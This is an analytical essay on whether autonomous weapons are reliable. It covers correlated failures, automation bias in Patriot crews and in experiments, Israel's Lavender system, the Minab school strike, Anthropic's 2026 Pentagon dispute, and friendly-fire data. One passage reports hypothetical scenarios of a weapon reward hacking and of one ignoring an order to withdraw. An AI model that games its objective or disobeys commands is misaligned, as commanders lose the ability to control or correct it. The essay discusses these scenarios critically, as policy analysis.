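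Two hypothetical fleets each have 1,000 drones, and in each operation every drone has to judge one harmless vehicle. In the first fleet, each drone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking its vehicle, and the drones err independently. In the second, all the drones share a flaw, and in 1 operation out of 1,000 the conditions trigger it and every drone attacks.

| In one operation | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
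|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no wrongful attacks | about 37 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of 1,000 | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

The fleet with the shared flaw looks better nearly all the time. An army could send it on 500 operations and have a 61 percent chance of seeing no wrongful attacks. The other fleet would make about 500 wrongful attacks over the same period, spread out so that commanders could investigate each one and adjust. When the shared flaw appears, a thousand wrongful attacks happen together, before commanders can adjust.

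Real fleets fall somewhere between the two columns, because drones in different places do not all encounter the same conditions. A flaw that involves a particular model of bus affects only the drones that encounter one, while a flaw that involves a date or a software update can affect every drone at once.

On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line and all their onboard computer systems shut down. Everyone knew the date line existed, but the tests had not revealed how the software would react to it. The incident shows that one flaw can disable a whole group of advanced weapons at once, though it is not evidence about targeting errors, since the jets attacked nobody.

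### Unfamiliar situations and enemies who create them

Engineers call a system brittle if its performance falls sharply outside the conditions it was built for. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment on image-recognition software that identified objects about as well as people did. When the software was shown patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines, it identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. People misidentify things too, but an officer can often guess when another person will do so, for instance in fog or at the end of a long shift. An officer would find it much harder to guess which scenes the software will misidentify, and so to keep a weapon that relies on it away from them.

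Testing can make a weapon less reliable in conditions the tests don't cover. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time they adjust the software to do better in those tests, they may make it worse in the tropics, and nobody would find out until an army used it there.

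War also differs from most other dangerous work because an enemy is trying to cause failures. Scharre writes that an enemy can hack into the software, feed the sensors false data, or exploit the weapon's predictable reactions to make it behave in a certain way. He calls the last method "behavioral hacking".

An enemy like this changes the calculations in the table, because the 1 in 1,000 chance applies only if the conditions for failure arise by accident. If an enemy learns what triggers the flaw and can produce it at will, the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from one to 1,000. The enemy might learn this by safely testing tricks on a captured drone. The army that owns the drones would have no warning, since the fleet's record until then would be excellent.

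Soldiers can also be deceived, by decoys or stolen uniforms, but Scharre points out that troops who hear a radio order to attack their own side might well dismiss it as a ruse. A trick that works on one drone will usually work on its copies in the same conditions, while a second patrol may not fall for a trick that fooled the first. His main example of the danger of hacking is a civilian case from 2015, when two hackers showed that they could take remote control of a moving car's brakes, steering and transmission.

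### Armies also fail together

Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield would make exactly the same mistake in the same way. This is plausible for mistakes of perception, since one crew may take a bus for an army truck while the next sees a bus. It is much less plausible for mistakes passed down from above, because a bad order can reach every unit within minutes and a bad doctrine can shape how a whole generation of officers fights. Wrong intelligence has the same effect, since any crew given the CIA's coordinates would have bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

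An internal U.S. Army investigation criticised the Patriot community's culture of "trusting the system without question". Many crews had learned this habit in training, so they were all liable to approve the same error.

This weakens the contrast between people and machines but does not remove it. A fleet of drones acts on the same orders and intelligence as the crews it replaces, and adds the flaws in its own software. It also has no soldier who might see children on the bus, refuse to fire and report back. Drones do not, however, feel the panic or desire for revenge that can spread through a unit of soldiers.

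Human crews may limit the harm from a mistaken order more by being slow than by refusing to obey. Suppose headquarters wrongly orders 1,000 crews to attack one vehicle each, and nine in ten would obey. If headquarters discovers its mistake only after the crews have acted, they make 900 wrongful attacks, compared with 1,000 if drones had received the order. But if the crews' attacks are spread evenly over a day and headquarters cancels the order after two hours, the crews make only about 75 attacks, while drones that finish in ten minutes still make all 1,000.

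Sending the drones out a few at a time, as in the bus example, would reduce this disadvantage. But the army would then lose some of the speed it bought them for, and in missile defence it needs that speed.

### Newer technical arguments

Scharre wrote before armies had fielded many weapons that depend on modern machine learning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, of Harvard and the U.S. Army War College, argue that such weapons need their own rules. They say an older weapon like the Harpy behaves predictably because its tracking functions are simple, while newer software is harder to interpret and can lose accuracy after deployment.

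They give solid evidence that armies use such weapons, listing systems from several countries, including Russia's Lancet, an exploding drone widely used in Ukraine that reportedly has AI targeting. Their evidence that these weapons fail in the ways they fear is weaker. They write that the risks are "not theoretical" and already visible in deployed systems, but their table of those risks illustrates them with scenarios, such as software trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Elsewhere they describe the risks as mirroring failures "already observed or anticipated", without saying which have been observed.

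The argument that autonomous weapons are brittle rests mostly on an analogy with civilian AI. The analogy is close because the weapons use the same kinds of neural networks and often draw on the same research. It gives good reason to expect the weapons to fail in unfamiliar places, but it does not show how often they will fail or whether soldiers would do better there.

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, conclude that people cannot reliably control these weapons. They draw on general AI research and invented scenarios, and cite no weapons test or combat incident. One risk they describe is "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on its designers' measure without doing what the designers wanted. In their scenario, the designers measure enemy presence by the sound of gunfire, so the weapon attacks building sites and fireworks. In another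 scenario, a weapon ordered to "defend at all costs" ignores a command to withdraw because it conflicts with that goal.

Both scenarios require a weapon that pursues a goal and chooses its own means. A drone whose software only labels images and steers towards trucks cannot choose its means, so these arguments apply more to future weapons built around general-purpose AI. Colijn and Podar's point about drift also applies to existing weapons. Uniforms, vehicles and terrain change during a war, so software trained on images from the war's first months will become less accurate unless someone retrains it.

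### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic, a leading AI developer, cited reliability in arguing against the use of its own model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. It had supplied Claude to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies for work such as intelligence analysis and planning, but its contracts excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Both exclusions conflicted with Hegseth's January order that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. He also told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*.

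Anthropic refused to drop the two exclusions. On February 26, its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), using the Trump administration's second name for the Department of Defense. Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that "frontier AI systems", the most advanced general-purpose models, "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that the guardrails such weapons need "don't exist today". He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

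Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had given the department's position earlier that day in a post mainly about authority. In the post, quoted in NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*, he denied that the department wanted to use AI to develop weapons "that operate without human involvement". He said it was asking only to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let "ANY company dictate the terms" of its operational decisions.

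The two sides' stated positions were close. Parnell said the department did not want the weapons that Anthropic refused to power, and Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". They disagreed about whether the limit should be in the contract, where the department could not change it alone. ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the department's proposed wording "made virtually no progress" on preventing either use.

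It was also unclear whether the department's rules still required human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that Hegseth's January memo had "apparently removed" that requirement. In April, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) still described the requirement as current.

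Amodei's warning deserves some weight because it was costly. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk in March. But Amodei gave no error rates or test results, and he was judging the models of February 2026. There is also no combat record to check his warning against. The Congressional Research Service found no public sign that the Pentagon used Claude or any other frontier model within an autonomous weapon. Amodei was also talking about general-purpose models, so his warning has little bearing on the Harpy or on a drone with software that only recognises tanks.

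In court, the government made its own reliability argument, against the safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the government's lawyer said the military feared that Anthropic was demanding "an operational veto" and that the software might contain restrictions unknown to the government. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government on September 25. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down mid-operation. The ship's guns that hold fire during a missile attack pose the same problem, but here the supplier would have chosen when the system stops.

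The majority in the ruling held that weighing the risks of new technology was the defense secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The ruling did not decide whether frontier models are reliable enough for weapons. A month earlier, a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

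## The case for making humans and machines check each other

In *Centaur Warfighting* (2016), Scharre calls the choice between humans and automation a false one and argues for combining them, as in chess tournaments where each player has a computer's help. He does not conclude from the Patriot shootdowns that people should take over the machine's work. His argument depends on people and software making different mistakes, so that each can catch errors the other would miss. A frightened soldier may mistake a bus for an army truck because he expects an attack, while software may do so because its training data did not include that model of bus.

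On this view, a person can be a valuable backup even if they judge targets less accurately than the machine. Suppose software wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless vehicles as targets, and a person would wrongly flag 1 in 20. If their errors are independent, a weapon that attacks only when both identify a target would attack 1 in 2,000 harmless vehicles. A second copy of the same software would add almost no protection because it would make nearly all the same mistakes.

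Most of the benefit disappears if the person tends to believe the software. A reviewer who approves nine in ten of its wrong proposals lowers the error rate only from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 111. The value of a human check therefore depends on how many of the machine's wrong proposals people refuse, and their skill when working alone is a poor guide to that.

### What the person is there to do

Scharre separates three roles a person can have in an attack. An essential operator does a task the weapon cannot do alone, such as recognising the target. A moral agent judges whether the attack is right, for instance whether destroying a target is worth the likely harm to civilians. A fail-safe steps in when the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

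One of his examples is C-RAM, an American gun system that protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its software tracks the incoming round, aims the gun and sets no-fire zones around friendly aircraft. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar shell, checks that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and authorises the shot. The software could complete the attack alone, so the operator serves as a fail-safe. The software also guards against the operator's mistakes, since its no-fire zones apply even if the operator overlooks an aircraft.

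Better software can replace the essential operator without replacing the other two roles. In *Army of None* (2018), Scharre, a former U.S. Army Ranger, recalls a girl of about five or six in Afghanistan who walked around his sniper team's position with goats while reporting on it to Taliban fighters. He thinks the laws of war would have allowed the team to shoot her because she was taking part in the fighting, but nobody considered it. More accurate recognition software would only have identified her more reliably as a scout.

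A person acting as a fail-safe needs enough time to look and think, information that does not come from the machine, the authority to refuse without being punished, and practice at catching the machine's mistakes. The Patriot crews of 2003 had little time, almost no independent information and the wrong kind of practice.

### Why Patriot crews did not catch the errors

The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown described a chain of small failures. The jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot radar picked it up. The battery's software classified objects partly by speed and flight path. Its criteria for anti-radar missiles were broad, to cover missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them. The battery sent a coded identification request and received no answer, probably because a power failure had disabled the jet's transponder. The battery's communications equipment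 was still in transit, so the crew had little outside information about what was flying nearby.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their screen showed a missile coming towards them, the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they fired. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the object as its flight path changed. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and not taught them to spot false alarms.

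The crew's approval added little because nearly everything they knew came from the system they were supposed to check. The missing transponder reply was weak evidence, though it looked like independent confirmation.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's postwar study of its human factors. His *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains why putting the launchers on standby did not prevent the second shootdown. Commanders wanted a "second look" before any further shot, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. When the false missile track appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. With the batteries in automatic mode, that order removed the last barrier to firing. The interceptor's seeker then searched for the nonexistent missile and found the U.S. Navy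 F/A-18.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and attributed it to hindsight. He writes that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

He traces the crews' trust in the system to the 1991 Gulf War. The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriots work lower, among aircraft, and crews were at first told not to use the automatic mode. After crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the war, the Army became confident in it, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

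Hawley also thinks people are badly suited to supervising automatic weapons. An operator who fires a weapon by hand is always involved, but one who supervises an automatic weapon may watch an uneventful screen for days and then have to understand a crisis at once. The general who commissioned Hawley's study described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Operators lose track of the situation and, over months, lose some of their skill. With an inadequately trained crew, Hawley writes, an automated weapon is "a de facto fully automated system", even if people are officially in control.

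Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 working paper, so his explanation is not just hindsight, although he also has an interest in showing that he was right. Later events also support his explanation. The Army changed its procedures after 2003 and began teaching crews to question the system's labels, but similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when the tests departed from the script.

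One human check did work. After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, and the batteries launched no more missiles in the invasion. Air Force commanders were not watching the same screens as the crews and had more than a minute to decide. But it was lucky that there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down. Engagements with them are often too short for a battery to ask permission, so Hawley says the decision effectively took the Patriot out of the fight.

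### Experiments on automation bias

The Patriot crews were under unusual pressure, but people also over-trust machines in calmer settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong instruction. The Tornado shootdown was an error of commission.

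They trace the bias to users, design and organisations, with a case study for each. For users, they examine Tesla's Autopilot. In its first fatal American accident, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film and ignoring alerts. U.S. regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. For design, they compare Airbus and Boeing cockpits and show that an interface can mislead even highly trained pilots. For organisations, they contrast the U.S. Army's reliance on the Patriot with the Navy's greater reliance on people in its Aegis ships.

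These cases show what over-trust can do, but not how common it is, because the study selected incidents that had gone wrong. Experiments give a better idea. In a 1999 study, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with instruments that were always correct. Some students also had an automated aid that usually worked. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the instruments in front of them contradicted it.

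Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a military version of the problem in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After their first answer, they received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied what they told participants about how thoroughly the source of the suggestion had been tested.

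People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the pictures and participants' confidence in their own ability also affected how readily they changed their answers. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course could leave them more prone to automation bias than no course. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures on a screen, with no lives at stake.

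In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed participants in a simulated drone mission a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked whether a particular image had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, though participants did not know this, and they then made a final choice about whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed with them, they usually reversed their judgment, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent.

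In that experiment, a poor adviser made people perform worse than they would have alone. This matters for any weapon in which software makes the first judgment and a person has the final say, because the arrangement is supposed to combine two opinions but may instead replace the better one with the worse. If people record their own judgment before seeing the machine's, the army can at least notice when the two differ. But participants in both experiments had answered first, and many still deferred to the advice.

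### Targeting software in Gaza

Most public information about how long officers spend approving proposals made by software comes from one journalistic investigation, *'Lavender'*, which Yuval Abraham published in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in April 2024. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described Lavender as software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

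According to the officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and contributed "zero added-value as a human". The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups' members were men.

That check could catch an error only when the software had marked a woman, so it would miss a police officer whose communications resembled a fighter's, or a man who had the same name as a militant. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there. Nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

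The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The 20-second and 10 percent figures are allegations by anonymous insiders, although several of them gave consistent accounts. There is no comparable figure for Israeli officers working without the software, so the testimony cannot show whether Lavender made more mistakes than people would have. If the testimony is accurate, though, the human approval was nominal.

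### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two American cruise missiles and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 156 to at least 175. An Associated Press reconstruction carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in July found no complete list of the dead.

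The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two U.S. officials who said a military inquiry had reached this conclusion in its preliminary findings. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of U.S. Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime. That standard is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction. President Trump said in June that he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States was responsible. The Pentagon had still not released its findings as of November 26, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

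Reports also broadly agree about the original mistake. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images had long shown a playground, separate entrances and walls dividing the school from the compound. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said that some analysts had noticed these changes but that the information never reached the main targeting database. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the changes in 2019 in a system not connected to the others.

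Accounts differ more on AI's role. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. These sources said the compound had probably been on a target list that people compiled over decades, and that the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

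Bloomberg's later reporting, as EconoTimes retells it, gives software a larger role. People involved in the internal review said that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, took in the outdated record and recommended the site as a target for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. These remain claims by unnamed people about an unpublished inquiry. Nobody has reported that Maven ordered or carried out the attack, and retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

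The two accounts are partly compatible. People failed to update the record, and Maven could then have passed on their mistake in a recommendation that made the outdated record look freshly checked. The public evidence doesn't show whether the same strike would have happened without Maven, since the site might have stayed on the old list and been approved anyway.

Albergotti's sources say people would normally also have reviewed the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the attack. But unless they compared new satellite images with older ones, they would have had little reason to doubt the record. More reviewers reading the same database would have repeated the error. An internet search or the image-comparison software available to the military could have revealed the school, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison. The case supports having machines check people as well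 as people check machines, since a machine might have caught the people's mistake.

Speed probably made checking harder. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, although teams had prepared many of the targets in advance and worked in parallel. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut some work on target lists from hours to minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review a target is now "exceedingly small".

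The Pentagon had also removed people whose work was to look for civilians. In 2025 it ended a programme for reducing civilian harm, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's own team was cut from ten members to one. According to Bloomberg's sources, no civilian-harm specialist assessed the school site before the strike. A specialist would have had reason to look for evidence that a target was not military, while the staff compiling the list were trying to produce targets.

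Central Command has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), also drawing on Bloomberg, describes dozens of changes to Maven that let it flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened its reviews of planned targets. But Maven cannot correct the main intelligence databases, so a person still has to act on its warnings. If nobody does, the next analyst may find the old entry unchanged, as happened after 2019.

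### Real and nominal checks

An army can test its human check by inserting wrong proposals into exercises without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If reviewers refuse 80 of 100 planted errors, the check removes most of the software's mistakes of that kind, but if they refuse only five, it removes very few. The overall refusal rate is less informative, because an officer who approves everything may have excellent software or may not be looking. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, because reviewers trained to spot a mislabelled bus may still miss a school in an old military compound.

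Such tests also need to count the real targets that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error but makes the weapon useless.

A human check is most likely to work against fixed targets. A building will still be there tomorrow, so a reviewer has time to order a new photograph or ask someone who knows the town, and a delay usually does little harm. The Minab strike hit a fixed target, so it shows a failure to use the available time and information more than it shows that such a check cannot work. When the target is moving or the reviewer must decide within seconds, the reviewer usually sees only what the machine displays.

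During a large missile attack, a person who insists on examining each target can do harm. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation then because operators could be overwhelmed, and he warns against trusting the machine too little as well as too much. People can still decide beforehand when to switch on the automatic mode and which parts of the sky to exclude. Commanders outside the battery can also withdraw the battery's authority after a first mistake, as the Air Force did in 2003. Officers who doubted false warnings of nuclear attack had only minutes, but they had reasons for doubt that were independent of the alarm.

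Hawley argues that to use such weapons prudently, crews must accept that the system is fallible, learn from experience when to trust it, and train at length on difficult cases. Developers must also test the weapon with expert users while they can still change the design. The Patriot crews of 2003 had none of this, so their record shows that human checks fail when crews are poorly prepared, but not how much well-prepared crews could add. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armies must also examine the results of their strikes, because otherwise they "can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse".

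## How often human decisions in combat go wrong

The first premise of the case for machines is that soldiers set a low standard. Whether that is true depends on how often soldiers make mistakes. Armies have counted friendly fire more carefully than most other errors because they know who was on their own side and examine their own dead.

### Counting friendly fire

In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 percent, and caused 15 percent of the nonfatal wounds. These figures come from *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the U.S. Congress. In the few earlier campaigns for which doctors had recorded the causes of wounds in enough detail, the study also found shares much higher than the 2 percent or so of casualties that military writers had long attributed to friendly fire, so the Gulf War was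 less exceptional than it had seemed.

| Deaths examined | Number | Share from friendly fire |
|---|---|---|
| One battalion in New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 99 | 13 percent |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 392 | 15 percent |
| Autopsied deaths from the Bougainville campaign | 91 | 24 percent |
| Autopsied deaths in Vietnam, 1967–68 | 500 | 10 percent |
| All U.S. forces, Gulf War, 1991 | 148 | 24 percent |

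In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the share was 17 percent of American casualties (19 of 109), according to CNA (2018), an American military research organisation.

Part of the variation comes from how easily investigators can identify the shooter. American tanks in 1991 fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave a distinctive trace on whatever they hit. In the Second World War, the crew of the cruiser Atlanta found 19 shell holes stained with green dye, which showed that the shells came from another American cruiser. Most weapons leave no such mark. For Vietnam, researchers counted only wounds from four types of weapon that almost certainly belonged to American or allied troops, so the true share was probably higher than 10 percent.

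The share also depends on how many soldiers the enemy kills. If Iraqi forces had killed ten times as many Americans in 1991, the same 35 deaths would have been 3 percent of the total, even though American gunners had made the same mistakes. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the congressional study, also compares the 35 deaths with the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed, which gives a figure well under 1 percent. Neither figure is an error rate per decision, because both leave out the times gunners correctly held fire.

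Mock battles at the Army's National Training Center in California provide something closer to an error rate. About 3.6 percent of artillery missions there hit friendly forces. Only a third of the missions hit anything, so about one in ten of those that hit something hit friendly forces. But soldiers may behave differently when nobody is trying to kill them. The Gulf War had no friendly-fire casualties from artillery, which the congressional study suggests was due to either luck or better navigation and communication.

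Many of these errors began before anyone aimed a weapon. The Army attributed 45 percent of 58 incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam mainly to poor coordination, 26 percent to misidentifying the target and 19 percent to inexperience. Better recognition could still prevent more than 26 percent of incidents, because a gunner who recognises a friendly tank can hold fire even if headquarters has told him that no friendly forces are nearby. In one computer simulation, friendly fire disappeared when forces had either perfect knowledge of everyone's position or perfect identification.

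CNA describes two incidents from 2003 in which wrong information from others misled pilots. Near Basra, American A-10 pilots saw orange on some vehicles and wondered whether it was the marking for friendly forces. A controller told them no friendly forces were near, so they decided the orange objects were rockets, attacked, and killed a British soldier. Near Nasiriyah, A-10s attacked a company of Marines at least eight times in about 20 minutes, after ground forces said there were no Americans north of a bridge. At least ten Marines died. Scharre's argument for human approval relies on an operator who can stop after the first bad shot, but these pilots did not know their first shot was a mistake.

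### Civilians mistaken for fighters

CNA found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. In these cases soldiers hit the people they aimed at, but had mistaken them for fighters. This was just as common as hitting civilians who were too close to a real target.

In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw people moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Fighters had attacked the post every day for a week. None of the people wore a woman's headscarf, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four. The girls, aged 6 to 17, had been cutting grass with sickles and were using their headscarves to carry it. Recognition software might also have mistaken a sickle for a rifle. It would not have felt threatened after a week of attacks,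 though its designers might have programmed it to treat that ridge as hostile.

An attack in Uruzgan province in February 2010 went wrong even though the Americans had time and several observers. The crew of a Predator drone watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts studying the same video reported that children were present, but they could reach the troops on the ground only through the drone crew, who did not pass this on. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles. Their pilots stopped when they saw people running away in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear, but by then there were 23 civilian casualties. A machine could have passed the analysts' report to the ground force unchanged, but to stop the attack when the pilots did, it would have needed to recognise that the clothes suggested women were present.

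Procedures can reduce such errors. After an incident at Bala Balouk in May 2009 killed at least 26 civilians, General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the international force in Afghanistan, changed how the force planned operations, which left soldiers with fewer decisions to make during combat. Planners looked for alternatives to bombs and artillery, such as positioning snipers beforehand. Intelligence staff studied normal life in an area so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake farming for an ambush.

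The force caused fewer civilian casualties, and CNA saw no apparent harm to the force's missions or increase in its losses. The fall in civilian casualties alone does not show how much the new procedures contributed, since the fighting also changed from year to year, and the attacks in Kunar and Uruzgan both happened after the reforms began. But the fall suggests that a machine should have to match an army that uses the best known procedures, because a machine that only did better than the force of 2008 might still do worse than the force of 2011.

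### The 2006 survey in Iraq

Soldiers also harm civilians deliberately. An Army mental health team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006. About 10 percent admitted damaging Iraqi property, or hitting or kicking a non-combatant, when it was not necessary (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). Soldiers who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

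*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 13 percent of the soldiers said they had damaged property unnecessarily, 6 percent said they had hit or kicked someone, and 37 percent said they had insulted or cursed non-combatants to their faces. Only 44 percent said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent person, although press reports in 2007 gave the figure as 55 percent.

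The answers about attitudes were also troubling. According to a summary by the campaign group Human Rights First, 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. In each group, 17 percent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. The U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes an official saying that troops with hostile thoughts had not acted on them. That is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who admitted mistreating people or property.

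This evidence supports Heller's point that stress and anger distort soldiers' behaviour. But the survey had no question about how many people the soldiers had unlawfully shot, so it gives no rate of wrongful engagements. Soldiers may also have hidden misconduct, even though the survey was anonymous.

Better procedures may reduce misconduct as well as misidentification. Warner and colleagues surveyed one brigade before and after its leaders used scenes from war films to discuss battlefield ethics. The share admitting unnecessary damage to property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 percent, and the share willing to report mistreatment rose from 36 to 59 percent. *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008), the report on the following year's survey, showed that admitted misconduct across the Army in Iraq rose until about the ninth or tenth month of a deployment and then declined. The brigade's second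 survey came after that point, and there was no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement might have happened without the training.

Soldiers in the 2007 survey slept an average of 5.6 hours a day. Junior soldiers who were short of sleep were more likely to report an accident or mistake caused by sleepiness. Officers who were short of sleep were no more likely to report one, perhaps because they didn't notice their own mistakes.

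### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The Airbus had just taken off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew had heard warnings of a possible attack around the July 4 holiday.

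The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. The system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter, and in the last minutes some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship.

A Navy inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty traced this belief to several mistakes. A sailor reported a military identification code, probably because he had left his equipment trained on the airfield and it picked up another aircraft's reply. The crew checked an airline timetable but did not match the aircraft to Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, most of which went out on a military channel that airliners do not monitor. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, the Vincennes fired two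 missiles.

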